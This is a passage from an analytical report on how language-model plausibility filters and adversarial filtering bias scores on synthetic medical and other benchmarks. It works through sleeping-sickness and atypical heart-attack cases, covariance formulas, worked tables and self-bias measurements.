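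But all of those cases were gambiense, which progresses slowly. CDC says the first stage lasts one month to a year and lists daytime sleepiness under the second stage, which can take more than a year to begin. The 2022 review by Franco and colleagues includes ten gambiense patients with a clear date of infection, none of whom was diagnosed within three months of infection. None of the review's 14 gambiense patients was a tourist.

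Some evidence does support the query. WHO says that sleep disorders can appear during the first stage. Urech, Neumayr and Blum (2011), in *Sleeping Sickness in Travelers*, reviewed cases from 1967 to 2010 and found that travellers often fall ill quickly. Of seven gambiense travellers with a known incubation period, four had symptoms in under 21 days. But only one of 14 gambiense travellers had daytime sleepiness, and that patient also had insomnia at night. Urech and colleagues also point out that any severe fever can make a patient sleepy.

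So the case is possible, but the symptoms and travel history aren't specific to sleeping sickness. Fever, rash, headache, neck pain and drowsiness are classic signs of bacterial meningitis, and malaria is a much more common cause of fever after a trip to the Congo. The timing would suit rhodesiense better, since 17 of the 21 rhodesiense patients in the 2022 review with a known date of exposure were diagnosed about one or two weeks after exposure. The query reads like a case of a safari tourist in East Africa, with the location changed to the Congo, the country with the most cases.

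Nobody could have caught smallpox anywhere in recent decades, though the expert who questioned its inclusion in TRINDS saw a possible connection with the mpox epidemic. The generator was instructed to pick regions where the disease is highly prevalent, and for smallpox there are none. The symptom filter would have no basis for rejecting the case, since a textbook description of smallpox matches smallpox. If a tested model answered "mpox", that would be the more sensible answer for a patient today, but the grader would probably mark it wrong.

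### Real patients who look wrong

A filter can also reject true cases. Some people have heart attacks without chest pain and may report only nausea, sweating or shortness of breath. This is more common in women, older people and people with diabetes. A model asked whether these symptoms "match" a heart attack could well answer no, because "match" implies a resemblance to the usual descriptions, and most of those begin with chest pain. Asking whether a heart attack *could* cause these symptoms would be fairer to these patients, but it would also let through more candidates with vague symptoms.

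A query about a pregnant trans man could fail the demographic question instead. Trans men who have a uterus and ovaries can become pregnant, and the TRINDS generator included trans men among its patient options. A filter that treats "man" and "pregnant" as incompatible would discard the query as describing a person who doesn't exist. In FBRT-LLM, it could discard the same query as a contradiction.

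Real patients can differ greatly from the textbook, as travellers with sleeping sickness show. Urech and colleagues collected 45 clinical reports of travellers with rhodesiense sleeping sickness. A sore at the site of the bite appeared in 84% of the travellers, compared with 19% of patients from regions where the disease is endemic. About 24% of the travellers had jaundice, which earlier descriptions of endemic patients had never mentioned. Only about 5% had daytime sleepiness by itself. These figures come mostly from published case reports, which may overrepresent striking cases, but the differences are large.

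A realistic traveller with the disease has a fever, a sore and perhaps yellow skin, and sleeps normally. A filter that relies on the textbook description would probably rate a sleepy man back from the Congo as more plausible. Typical symptoms vary between groups of patients, so a generator that changes the patient but keeps the classic symptoms can produce an unusual patient whose symptoms are wrong for their group.

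Adding a question about geography would lead the filter to reject the farm worker in KwaZulu-Natal, but also some real cases. Ethiopia reported six cases of sleeping sickness in 2022, its first since 1991 (Franco and colleagues, 2024). A filter whose knowledge ended in 2021 could reasonably, but wrongly, have rejected those patients. *Rhodesiense Human African Trypanosomiasis (Sleeping Sickness) in a Traveler Returning from Zimbabwe* (Wendt, Tobolowsky and colleagues, 2025) describes an American who fell ill in August 2024 after a trip to Zimbabwe, and mentions three more travellers who caught the disease in the same region, which had reported no cases since 2019.

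### Why a model may take "typical" for "plausible"

A language model learns to predict the next word (strictly, the next token, which may be part of a word) in a huge amount of existing text. It therefore assigns higher probabilities to descriptions that resemble what it has read. Perplexity is the usual measure of how unfamiliar a text is to a model. For a text of *N* words, *w*<sub>1</sub> to *w*<sub>*N*</sub>, it is

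perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log P(*w*<sub>*i*</sub> | *w*<sub>1</sub>, …, *w*<sub>*i*−1</sub>))

A text has low perplexity when a language model can easily predict each word from the words before it. Textbooks and exam questions repeat the classic presentation of a disease many times, so a description of a heart attack with crushing chest pain should usually have lower perplexity than a description of one with only nausea. If the filter relies on familiarity to judge plausibility, it will favor typical patients over atypical ones who could also exist.

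Several experiments have compared the probability a language model gives a sentence with the plausibility of the event it describes. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) found that five models gave lower probabilities to descriptions of implausible events. But superficial features of the sentences also affected the probabilities, in ways that differed from human judgements. The paper concludes that the raw probability of a description does not directly measure its plausibility.

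In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) found conditions in which every model they tested, including Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Mistral NeMo, did worse than chance. The models rated a car as more likely to get a parking ticket from a brake than from an explorer. Only the explorer could possibly hand out a ticket, but "brake" often appears near "car" in text. The KwaZulu-Natal query may benefit in a similar way, because Africa, farms and sleeping sickness are often mentioned together.

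Other results are more favourable to the models. *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (2024) defends the use of log probabilities but acknowledges that irrelevant context can distort them. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) found a direction in models' internal representations of sentences that separates probable events from improbable ones. A sentence's position along this direction correlated very well with people's ratings of how likely the event was. A model's internal representations may therefore contain better information about an event's likelihood than the probability the model assigns to the sentence.

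That is encouraging, but agreement with people about likelihood isn't quite what a filter needs. A filter that reproduced human ratings exactly would still rate a heart attack without chest pain below a classic one, and a strict enough threshold would discard the case. A single likelihood scale can also miss distinctions that people make. In the experiments in *Shades of Zero* (2025), people could readily tell impossible events from inconceivable ones, yet they gave both about the same likelihood, close to zero. A filter should therefore assess whether a case is possible separately from how likely it is.

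All of this research used descriptions of events unrelated to patients. The filter also answers a question about the query rather than calculating the query's probability, which makes it more like the language models that researchers use to judge other models' answers.

Such judges seem to favour familiar text. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) tested eight models and found that they gave low-perplexity text higher marks than human raters did, whether or not the models had written it. The paper suggests that this explains why models favour their own answers.

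*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested that explanation on nine models with public weights. If familiarity were the whole cause, a judge should stop favouring its own answers when the comparison is limited to text it finds very familiar. Among the most familiar quarter of answers, the preference ratio (where 1 means no preference) was 1.48 for programming problems and 1.03 for HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations. Something besides familiarity therefore affects the programming results, while little preference remained in the health results.

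These judges rated the quality of answers, so their preference for familiar text is only indirect evidence of how a filter treats patients. Tests of diagnosis are also indirect evidence. *MIMIC-RD* (Eiz AlDin and Wu, 2026) found that models performed poorly on 145 real patients with rare diseases. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Rare Disease Diagnosis* (Gupta, Sridhar and colleagues, 2025) used 176 cases from *House M.D.*, a television series about illnesses that are hard to diagnose. Four models named the right disease in 16% to 39% of these cases.

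A filter has an easier task than these models had, because its prompt names the disease and it only has to recognise whether the case fits. Gupta and colleagues also report that the newer generation of models did 2.3 times as well as the older one. The newest models they tested, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are well behind the best available in late 2026. A current model would probably reject fewer rare cases by mistake than the one that filtered TRINDS in 2024.

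### How clinicians judge plausibility

Clinicians' ratings are the obvious standard for a filter, but clinicians don't all rate the same property. In *Can AI-Generated Clinical Vignettes in Japanese Be Used Medically and Linguistically?*, Yanagita, Yokokawa and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write 202 short case histories, each about a different disease or condition. Three physicians each scored every case out of five for medical accuracy. The combined score was at least 13 out of 15 for 118 cases (58%), while 78 cases needed changes and 6 were inadequate.

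One criterion was whether the age of onset, symptoms and course were "typical" of the disease. That suits material for teaching junior doctors, but it would lower the score of an accurate case about a heart attack without chest pain. If a developer tuned a filter to agree with these physicians, the filter would learn to keep typical cases more often than atypical ones.

The medical scores also correlated with the language scores, at 0.43. GPT-4 may have made both kinds of mistake in the same cases. Clumsy wording may also have made the physicians trust the medical content less, which would mean that familiar text can sway human raters too.

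Spitale, Schneider and colleagues (2023) report a similar figure for a very different task in *Exploring the role of AI in classifying, analyzing, and generating case reports*. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo further to write fictional reports of assisted suicide like those of the Dutch review committees, and 60% of the results were plausible. The two figures don't establish a general rate at which models write plausible cases, because a believable report for an ethics committee has little in common with a typical case of a disease.

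Villagomez-Garcia, Martínez-Miranda and Rodríguez-González (2026), in *Natural language processing for suicidal behavior detection in short Spanish clinical notes*, assessed plausibility separately from the label. Five clinical psychologists read 20 real and 20 synthetic texts, mixed together, each giving a patient's answers in a first mental-health interview. They judged whether each text could realistically have come from a patient and, without seeing the intended label, assigned it to one of four categories, from no suicidal behaviour to a suicide attempt. The researchers say most of the synthetic texts agreed with their labels, but they give no figure for this or for the share that seemed plausible.

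A similar exercise in the same study gives a reason to doubt that agreement. Five specialists, again working only from the text, put 25% of the 20 real texts in the right category, no better than choosing among the four at random. The original diagnoses had come from a full interview and standard questionnaires. Every text came from a real patient, so a filter would have been wrong to reject any of them as implausible, even though the specialists could not tell the right category from the text.

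## How discarding cases moves a score

A filter that rejects real patients leaves gaps in a benchmark, but it changes the tested model's score only if the model does better or worse, on average, on the rejected cases than on the cases that remain.

### The covariance formula

Let *s* be the tested model's score on a candidate, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let *a* be the chance that the filter keeps that candidate. Write E for an average over all *N* candidates. E[*a*] is then the acceptance rate, and the filter keeps about *N* × E[*a*] candidates. The model answers about *N* × E[*s a*] of these correctly, so its average after filtering is

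E[*s* | kept] = E[*s a*] / E[*a*]

The covariance of *s* and *a* is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, Cov(*s*, *a*) = E[*s a*] − E[*s*] E[*a*]. It is positive when the filter tends to keep the candidates that the model gets right. Substituting it into the formula gives

E[*s* | kept] = E[*s*] + Cov(*s*, *a*) / E[*a*]

Filtering shifts the average score by Cov(*s*, *a*) / E[*a*]. The same formula gives the shift for valid cases when every average is taken over the valid candidates only.

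The shift is zero if the filter keeps every candidate with the same probability, or if the model is equally accurate on every candidate. If both the probability of being kept and the model's accuracy vary, the shift is zero only when they are uncorrelated. This can happen by chance, for example if the filter discards some very hard cases and enough very easy ones to balance them.

Survey statisticians use the same formula for people who don't respond. Bethlehem (2009), in *Can We Make Official Statistics with Self-Selection Web Surveys?*, applies it to web surveys, where *a* is a person's chance of taking part and *s* is the person's answer. He also gives a simpler version for people who can't take part because they have no internet access. Applied to a filter, it is

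shift = share discarded × (score on kept cases − score on discarded cases)

A high acceptance rate limits how far discarding cases can move a score. Suppose a model is right on 82.5% of valid candidates and the filter keeps 90% of them. The model's score on the kept cases is 91.7% (82.5/90) if it would have got every discarded case wrong, and 80.6% (72.5/90) if it would have got them all right. With an acceptance rate of 99%, the score can't rise above 83.3%.

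That limit applies only to the overall score. A filter that keeps 98% of candidates could still reject every traveller if travellers make up 2% of the set. The few rejected cases may also be the most unusual ones. Bethlehem similarly points out that as the share of people without internet access shrank, those still offline may have become less and less like everyone else.

The formula doesn't include the number of candidates, so enlarging the benchmark doesn't reduce the bias. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng summed up his version of this result as "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves", and *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) reviews it.

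Bethlehem gives the example of the 2006 Dutch election. Three polls of 1,000 to 2,500 people from web panels missed the parties' results by an average of 1.3 to 2.0 seats, even after weighting. A survey of 2,600 people drawn at random from the population register missed by an average of 0.4 seats. The random survey also used face-to-face interviews, so how people were chosen may not explain the whole difference.

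### A thousand candidates

Suppose that a generator writes 1,000 candidates, of which 800 are valid.

| Kind of candidate | Number | Model is right on | Filter keeps | Kept | Kept and right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical, valid | 600 | 90% | 95% | 570 | 513 |
| Atypical, valid | 200 | 60% | 50% | 100 | 60 |
| Invalid | 200 | (see below) | 10% | 20 | (see below) |

The model is right on 540 typical and 120 atypical cases, so its true score on valid cases is 660/800, or 82.5%. Filtering raises the score by three points, to 85.5% (573 of the 670 remaining valid cases).

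Within each kind of case, the filter's decisions here do not depend on whether the model would answer correctly. The score still rises because atypical cases are both harder for the model and more likely to be discarded. If the filter also tended to reject the particular cases the model gets wrong, the score would rise more.

The simpler formula gives the same result. The filter discards 130 valid cases, 16.25% of the total, and the model would have got 87 of them right, or 66.9%. The accuracy gap between kept and discarded cases is therefore 18.6 points, and 16.25% of 18.6 is 3.0 points.

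Meng's approach converts the three-point bias into the size of a perfectly random sample that would have the same expected squared error. For an accuracy of 82.5%, a random sample of *n* cases has an expected squared error of 0.825 × 0.175 / *n*, which equals the square of the bias when *n* is about 160. By this measure, the filtered benchmark estimates accuracy no better than 160 randomly chosen valid cases would, even if it contains 10,000 queries.

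The 20 invalid cases that pass the filter can also raise or lower the score, depending on what is wrong with them. If their labels are wrong, a model that answers sensibly will usually lose marks. If it loses all 20, the published score is 573/690, or 83.0%. But an impossible patient with textbook symptoms may be easy to diagnose, and if the model gets all 20 right, the score is 85.9%.

The 83.0% is close to the true 82.5% only because two errors nearly cancel, and they won't cancel in the same way for another model. A model that is right on 85% of typical and 75% of atypical cases also has a true score of 82.5%. If it too is marked wrong on all 20 invalid cases, it scores 81.1% on the filtered benchmark, about two points below the first model, even though the two are equally accurate.

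A biased filter can still be much better than none. Without any filter, the first model could score as low as 66.0%, because up to 200 bad labels would count against it.

### A measured case from grammar

To calculate the shift for a real benchmark, we need the tested model's score on the valid cases that the filter rejected. Tang and Qu (2026) measured this score for grammar tests in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*. Each item is a pair of sentences that differ in one respect, such as word choice or agreement. A tested model gets the item right if it gives the sentence labelled acceptable a higher probability.

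Tang and Qu used 348 English sentence pairs, each with about 20 human judgements, and 1,693 pairs in Quebec French, each with 12. Their main filter used the language model Gemini 3.8 Flash to rate every sentence from 1 to 5 and flagged a pair if the acceptable sentence didn't get the higher rating. They then tested ten open models on the pairs whose labels most human judges supported. The models scored 18.9 points lower on the flagged pairs than on the others.

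Their figures fit neatly into the simpler formula:

| Pairs that humans supported | Flagged | Share | Gap in score | Implied rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quebec French | 341 of 1,581 | 21.6% | 19.1 points | 4.1 points |
| English | 23 of 329 | 7.0% | 15.7 points | 1.1 points |

The gap is similar in both languages. The French scores rise much more because the filter discards three times as large a share of the good pairs.

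Human filters would cause some of this too. Pairs that a single human judge flagged, but the other judges supported, were 13.7 points harder for the models, so odd sentences seem to be hard for models whoever does the filtering. In French, the models scored 3.4 points higher on the version filtered by Gemini than on the one filtered by human judges. In English, and in a later Dutch experiment, the two versions gave almost the same average. There is therefore strong evidence that a language model's filter rejects harder items, but mixed evidence that it inflates scores more than a human filter does.

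At most two of the 45 pairs of models swapped places in the rankings between the unfiltered, human-filtered and model-filtered versions. All ten models were small, with nine billion parameters or fewer, and made many mistakes. Even the most biased filter can add at most two points to the score of a model that gets 98% of valid cases right.

### Strict and loose filters

A developer can usually make a filter stricter by changing its threshold or its prompt. The table shows the results of four settings on the same 1,000 candidates, assuming that the tested model loses every invalid case.

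| Filter | Keeps typical / atypical / invalid | Invalid share of benchmark | Score on valid cases | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% / 100% / 100% | 20.0% | 82.5% | 66.0% |
| Loose | 99% / 80% / 40% | 9.6% | 83.6% | 75.6% |
| Medium | 95% / 50% / 10% | 2.9% | 85.5% | 83.0% |
| Strict | 85% / 15% / 1% | 0.4% | 88.3% | 88.0% |

The loose filter leaves so many bad labels that the published score is about seven points too low. The strict filter removes nearly all of these, but it also leaves few atypical cases, so the score is 5.5 points too high. An expert who checked a sample of the strict benchmark would find almost nothing wrong, because the sample would not include the discarded cases.

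Tang and Qu found the same trade-off when they had three language models judge sentence pairs in two ways. When the models chose the better sentence of each English pair, they flagged only 9% to 20% of the pairs whose labels most other judges did not support. When they rated each sentence separately, they flagged 38% to 52% of those pairs. But across the two languages, the ratings also flagged 5.4% to 23.2% of the pairs whose labels at least three quarters of the judges supported.

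Cho and Lee (2026), in *RARE*, deliberately chose a strict filter for the questions they generate to test document search. A language model checks each question for five faults, such as giving away its own answer, and any one fault leads to rejection. Human reviewers examined 120 rejected questions and 120 accepted ones, and found that 59 of the rejected questions were acceptable and 12 of the accepted ones were flawed.

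Cho and Lee argue that losing some valid content is better than keeping flawed questions. That is reasonable if the lost questions are about as hard as the others. If they are harder, the strict filter replaces an error that a careful reader could find with one that nobody can see in the finished benchmark. The filter also let some flawed questions through. Cho and Lee stress that these made up only 4.2% of everything the reviewers examined, including items from an earlier filtering stage, but they made up 10% of the accepted questions.

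Requiring a candidate to pass several checks also widens the gap between the shares of typical and atypical cases that remain, even if each check accepts the two at similar rates. Suppose each check accepts 90% of typical cases and 80% of atypical ones, and the checks make their mistakes independently. After five checks, 59% of the typical cases remain but only 33% of the atypical ones.

Benchmark builders may treat difficulty as a sign of a bad label. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built *RankJudge*, which tests whether language models can spot which of two conversations contains a flaw. They removed the hardest 5% of items because a human review had found that ambiguous and wrong labels were concentrated there. Doing so reduces labeling problems, but it also necessarily raises the average score. Their ranking of the models was almost identical when they put the items back.

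### Uneven survival in FBRT-LLM

FBRT-LLM, a medical dataset, retains 3,558 of its 14,520 candidates (120 for each of 121 seeds). That is 24.5%, or an average of about 29 per seed. Pfohl and colleagues report that the number retained varied between seeds, and the size of the sample they sent to human raters limits how much it could have varied.

For that sample, they took ten questions from each of the 121 seeds, or all the surviving questions if there were fewer than ten. The sample would have contained 1,210 questions if every seed had had at least ten survivors, but it contained 661. At most 66 seeds could have contributed ten questions, because 67 would have contributed 670, so at least 55 seeds had fewer than ten survivors out of 120.

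The sample includes every surviving question from the seeds with fewer than ten survivors, so the 2,897 questions left out must have come from the more productive seeds. There are at most 66 of these, so they had an average of at least 44 omitted questions each, in addition to the ten in the sample. They therefore kept at least 54 of their 120 candidates on average, or 45%.

No seed could have more than 110 questions left out of the sample, so at least 27 seeds must have had ten or more survivors. Those 27 account for 270 of the 661 sampled questions, which leaves at most 391 for the other 94 seeds, or an average of at most about four each. If more than 27 seeds had that many survivors, the average for the rest would be lower.

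This inference from published totals doesn't show that the plausibility filter caused the difference, because Pfohl and colleagues report only the combined losses from the filter, the removal of duplicates and the manual review. A seed whose 120 rewrites were nearly identical would lose most of them as duplicates even if the filter accepted every one.

Uneven survival changes the score only if the seeds also differ in how often their questions draw biased answers from the tested model. If the seeds that lost the most questions were more likely to draw biased answers, the loss would make the model look fairer than it is. Taking at most ten questions per seed reduces this problem because it stops the seeds with the most surviving questions from dominating. In the full set of 3,558 questions, at most 66 seeds supply at least 89% of the total.

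RankJudge is one of the few projects to report how many cases each check removed. Tang and colleagues generated 400 pairs of conversations in each of three fields, and their automatic checks kept 304 in machine learning, 274 in finance and 243 in biomedicine. Nearly all the difference came from a check that the source document supported every claim, which removed 101 pairs in biomedicine but only 38 in machine learning. The checks may have been stricter on biomedicine, or the generator may have made more mistakes there. Either way, a single acceptance rate for all three fields would have hidden the difference.

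### Spectrum bias

Studies of diagnostic tests can have a similar problem, now called spectrum bias. In 1978, Ransohoff and Feinstein asked why many tests looked excellent in early studies and then disappointed in practice. One reason was that the studies had included too narrow a range of patients. One of their examples was carcinoembryonic antigen, a blood marker for bowel cancer.

Suppose a blood test detects 90% of advanced cancers and 40% of early ones. In a study where 80% of the cancers are advanced, it detects 80% of all the cancers. In a clinic where only 30% are advanced, the same test detects 55%, because more of the patients have early cancers.

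A plausibility filter can bias a language model's score in this way by keeping the textbook cases and discarding the others. Some researchers prefer the term "spectrum effect", because a test does perform differently in different clinics and each figure can be right for that clinic's patients. Likewise, the 85.5% in the worked example is correct for a population in which 15% of valid cases are atypical, but wrong for the original population, in which 25% are.

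### Adversarial filtering

Other benchmark developers deliberately bias the score in the opposite direction. In adversarial filtering, they test one or more models on a large pool of questions and keep the questions the models get wrong. A question's chance of being kept then falls as the score on it rises, so the covariance is negative and the average score drops.

From eight medical datasets, *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (Shao, Tang and colleagues, 2025) kept 862 questions that fewer than half of the tested models had answered correctly. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 88.2% on the full MedQA exam set but 32.2% on the questions selected from it. *MedXpertQA* (2025) began with 37,543 questions and removed any that a model answered correctly in every attempt or that were too easy for people. This left 4,737, and checks for similarity and quality removed only 277 more.

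*KMMMU* (2026), a Korean test that combines text and images, put 68,214 questions through four models in turn and discarded each question as soon as a model answered it correctly. All four models had therefore failed all 3,466 remaining questions.

These benchmarks are useful for comparing strong models that all score near 90% on the original questions. But a score of 32.2% doesn't mean GPT-4o fails two thirds of medical exam questions. The result also depends on which models did the filtering. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) applied such a filter to four language tests and found that a stronger model tended to remove more examples in the first round. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) warns that the method can remove all the questions on skills the filtering model has already mastered,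 even if the task requires those skills.

Adversarial filtering also concentrates bad labels, whereas a plausibility filter is supposed to remove them. Suppose 30 of 1,000 questions have wrong labels, and a model answers 90% of the others correctly. If the developer discards every question where the model's answer matches the label, 97 good questions remain, along with most or all of the 30 bad ones, because a sensible answer doesn't match a wrong label. Nearly a quarter of the new benchmark could then be mislabelled, compared with 3% of the old one. *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets* (2024), whose method removes easy questions among others, acknowledges that the share of errors may rise in this way.

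Some pipelines use both kinds of selection. In *How to Get Your LLM to Generate Challenging Problems for Evaluation*, Patel, Reddy and Bahdanau (2025) built maths problems one step at a time and kept a step only if two other models both reached the intended answer. They then discarded about 75% of the finished problems that GPT-4o-mini could solve. The first selection favours steps that models find easy, and the second favours problems that are hard overall. These biases push the score in opposite directions, but they act on different features of a problem, so there is no reason to expect them to cancel.

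The second selection had an effect on the document questions that is large enough to estimate. Patel and colleagues started with 1,000 questions and randomly discarded half of those that GPT-4o-mini had answered correctly twice, which left 671. GPT-4o-mini must therefore have answered about 658 of the original questions correctly both times, an accuracy of at least 66%. It scored 50.2% on the final benchmark.

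## When generator, filter and tested model share blind spots

In the worked example, the filter discards half of the atypical cases, but it is no more likely to discard the ones that the tested model would get wrong. That assumption may fail if the same model, or a similar one, writes the cases, filters them and takes the test.

A blind spot is a kind of case that a model consistently gets wrong. The argument that shared blind spots inflate scores runs as follows:

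1. The generator has learned a typical pattern for each disease and mostly writes cases that fit it.
2. The filter has learned a similar pattern and rejects many of the valid cases that don't fit.
3. The tested model has learned a similar pattern too, so it would have failed many of the missing cases.
4. The score is therefore too high. It rises further if wrong labels stay in the benchmark because all three models make the same mistake.

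Travellers with sleeping sickness often have a sore where the fly bit them and sometimes have jaundice, but they are less often sleepy than the textbook patient. A model that had learned about the disease mainly from descriptions of patients in endemic regions would generate cases with sleepy patients. As a filter, it might reject a case about a jaundiced traveller who sleeps normally. When tested, it might diagnose that traveller with hepatitis, but the benchmark would not reveal the error because the case would have been left out.

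### The thousand candidates again

As before, the tested model's true score on the 800 valid candidates is 82.5%. The filter keeps 100 of the 200 atypical cases and 570 typical ones, and the model gets 513 of those 570 right. Suppose the 100 atypical cases kept now include 96 of the 120 that the model gets right and only 4 of the 80 that it gets wrong. The model then scores 609/670, or 90.9%, on the valid kept cases, compared with 85.5% when the filter's errors were unrelated to the model's.

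The acceptance rates are the same, but the covariance between the filter's decisions and the model's answers has grown. The model would now have answered 39.2% of the discarded valid cases correctly, down from 66.9%. The table adds two other filters that also keep 570 typical and 100 atypical cases.

| Overlap between the filter's errors and the model's | Kept, of 120 atypical cases the model gets right | Kept, of 80 it gets wrong | Score on valid kept cases |
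|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 40 | 85.5% |
| Partial | 78 | 22 | 88.2% |
| Strong | 96 | 4 | 90.9% |
| Reversed | 40 | 60 | 82.5% |

The acceptance rate for each kind of case is the same under all four filters, so publishing these rates would not distinguish the filters. With strong overlap, the model appears to do better on atypical patients (96%) than on typical ones (90%), although its true accuracy on atypical cases is 60%. By Meng's measure, this benchmark estimates accuracy no better than about 20 randomly chosen valid cases would.

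The overlap also makes equally good models score differently. A second model with the same accuracy on each kind of case, but with errors unrelated to the filter's, would score 85.5%, 5.4 points below the first. The 20 invalid cases that pass the filter could widen the gap. If the first model gives the same wrong answers as the labels in all 20, while the second answers sensibly and is marked wrong each time, the published scores would be 91.2% and 83.0%.

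### What a generator leaves out

Text written by language models tends to have truncated "tails", meaning fewer extreme or rare outputs than human writing, according to *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025). This fits the first step of the argument, but it describes text in general, not medical cases.

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) studied this more closely in translation in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write passages in Bemba and Aymara, two languages with little text online, and asked for a range of topics, lengths and styles. Each model's passages were more like its own passages on other topics than like the other models' passages. All three models also used a less varied vocabulary than human writers.

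The same models wrote much more varied English, and their vocabularies were about equally diverse. A medical generator working in English may therefore leave out less than these results suggest. Rare diseases might still cause the same problem as little-used languages, because models have seen few examples of either, but the experiment did not test that.

A better objection is that writing a case is easier than solving it. The generator starts from the name of the disease, so it may be able to list the unusual signs on request, yet fail to recognise the disease from those signs alone. The blind spot would then affect the tested model but not the generator. How much a generator leaves out probably depends heavily on the prompt. The prompt for the TRINDS symptom changer specified common symptoms, whereas Bergamaschi and colleagues asked for atypical presentations and gave the model a reference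 article to work from.

### Hard cases and the filter

A filter can discard hard cases even if it shares no particular misconception with the tested model. *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* describes an experiment with MATH, a set of human-written maths problems. The researchers treated every problem as well defined and correctly answered, then asked a language model, Qwen-Plus, to rate each one on those qualities. Qwen-Plus tended to give harder problems lower ratings, and so did GPT-4o mini.

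The researchers traced the lower ratings of harder problems to the length of the model's analysis. Harder problems are longer and need more working, which gives the model more chances to make an error and reject a good problem. Once the researchers controlled for this length, difficulty was no longer significantly related to the rating. Some of the low ratings may also have been right, since a difficult problem is more likely to have a wrong answer in the key. Still, a developer who discarded every problem with a low rating would lose more hard problems than easy ones.

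It is less clear that this carries over to a plausibility filter. The filter doesn't have to diagnose the patient, so it may accept a case that the same model would get wrong as a test question. This is the main reason to doubt the second step of the argument. Settling it would require comparing one model's filtering decisions with its test answers on the same cases, which neither Asiedu and colleagues nor Pfohl and colleagues report.

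### Mistakes that models share

If the filter and the tested model are different models, the argument also depends on them making similar mistakes. The largest study of this is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). It measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong, using hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards.

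| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong option | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

Models would be expected to agree on wrong answers more often than random choice predicts, however, because some wrong options would tempt anyone. Errors in the answer key also count as shared mistakes. When the key is wrong, all the models that give the right answer are marked as making the same mistake, and this happens more often with more accurate models. The 60% therefore probably overstates how many real blind spots the models share.

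There is some medical evidence too. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* (Gündoğdu Öğütlü, Solomon and Çelik, 2026) tested models from five companies on 100 multiple-choice questions in English and Turkish. The models made only 23 errors in 1,000 answers. Five questions drew two or more errors, and on each of these, every model that was wrong chose the same option. This pattern is striking, but it comes from only five questions.

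In *ClinEdge*, Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026) used cases closer to those that a plausibility filter might discard. They selected 32 real cases, mostly in orthopaedics and with medical images, because each had a feature that experts expected to mislead a system relying on familiar patterns. All seven systems they tested, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, failed the same 11 cases. On average, two systems had the same result, pass or fail, on 74.4% of cases, compared with the 66.8% expected if their failures had been independent.

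That difference is modest, and some of it must come from the cases being unequally hard. In nine of the 11 multiple-choice cases, more than half of the systems picked the same incorrect answer. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because several of the wrong options were answers that systems had already given when asked without options, so the questions were partly designed to attract those mistakes. The cases also rely on images, which makes the results less informative about written queries.

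*Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models* identifies five kinds of error, including one in which a model recognises clues to a rare disease but still puts a common disease first. A filter with the same tendency could judge that the symptoms in a rare disease case don't match the case's label.

*LiveMedBench* provides the best medical evidence against shared blind spots. It compared the 100 cases on which each model did worst and found a mean Jaccard similarity (the number of cases on both models' lists divided by the number on at least one) of 0.24. The paper calls this low and concludes that the failures are specific to each model.

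A similarity of 0.24 means that two models share about 39 of their 100 worst cases. Two random lists of 100 would share about 10 in a benchmark of 1,000 cases, and fewer in a larger one. The models therefore share more weaknesses than chance would predict, though most of their worst cases still differ. For a filter and a tested model of different kinds, the partial overlap in the table of filters is probably more realistic than the strong one.

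### Self-bias in generated benchmarks

The argument predicts self-bias, the tendency of a benchmark made by a model to favour that model. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, measured this by having seven models each write benchmarks in maths and language understanding. Because the benchmarks differed in difficulty, they used relative scores:

*R* = the model's accuracy / the average accuracy of a group of reference models

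self-bias = *R* on the model's own benchmark − *R* on a human-written benchmark

The average self-bias was 0.103 in maths and 0.058 in language understanding. A model that was average on the human-written maths benchmark would therefore score about 10% above average on one it had generated itself.

Yuan and colleagues then separated three causes. To measure the effect of wrong labels, they had the tested model label human-written questions. For the choice of questions, they had the tested model write the questions, had them reworded, and took the labels from another model, OpenAI's o3-mini. For style, they had the tested model reword human-written questions and kept the human labels. Wrong labels accounted for 67% of the total in maths and 80% in language understanding, the choice of questions for 18% and 11%, and style for 15% and 9%.

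In TRINDS, each rewrite inherits its disease label from a human-written seed, so the generator can't introduce its own wrong answer as directly. The largest source of self-bias in these experiments is therefore mostly absent. The filter could bring some of it back by keeping a rewrite whose inherited label is wrong but matches what the tested model would say.

The proposed remedies begin with the individual questions. The generators share lists of topics, reword one another's questions, and see other models' answers before they settle on a label. The developers then pool the questions from several generators, giving more weight to those whose benchmarks agree best with the pool. In a second set of maths experiments, with more reference models, the steps had these effects:

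| Method | Self-bias | Correlation with human-written benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| One generator | 0.121 | 0.79 |
| With shared topics, rewording and label checks | 0.100 | 0.84 |
| With questions pooled equally | 0.022 | 0.92 |
| With weighted pooling | 0.014 | 0.94 |

Across all tasks and methods, the average self-bias fell from 0.113 to 0.009. Most of the reduction in the maths experiments came from pooling. With equal pooling, self-bias fell from 0.031 with three generators to 0.008 with seven. Writing four times as many questions made almost no difference.

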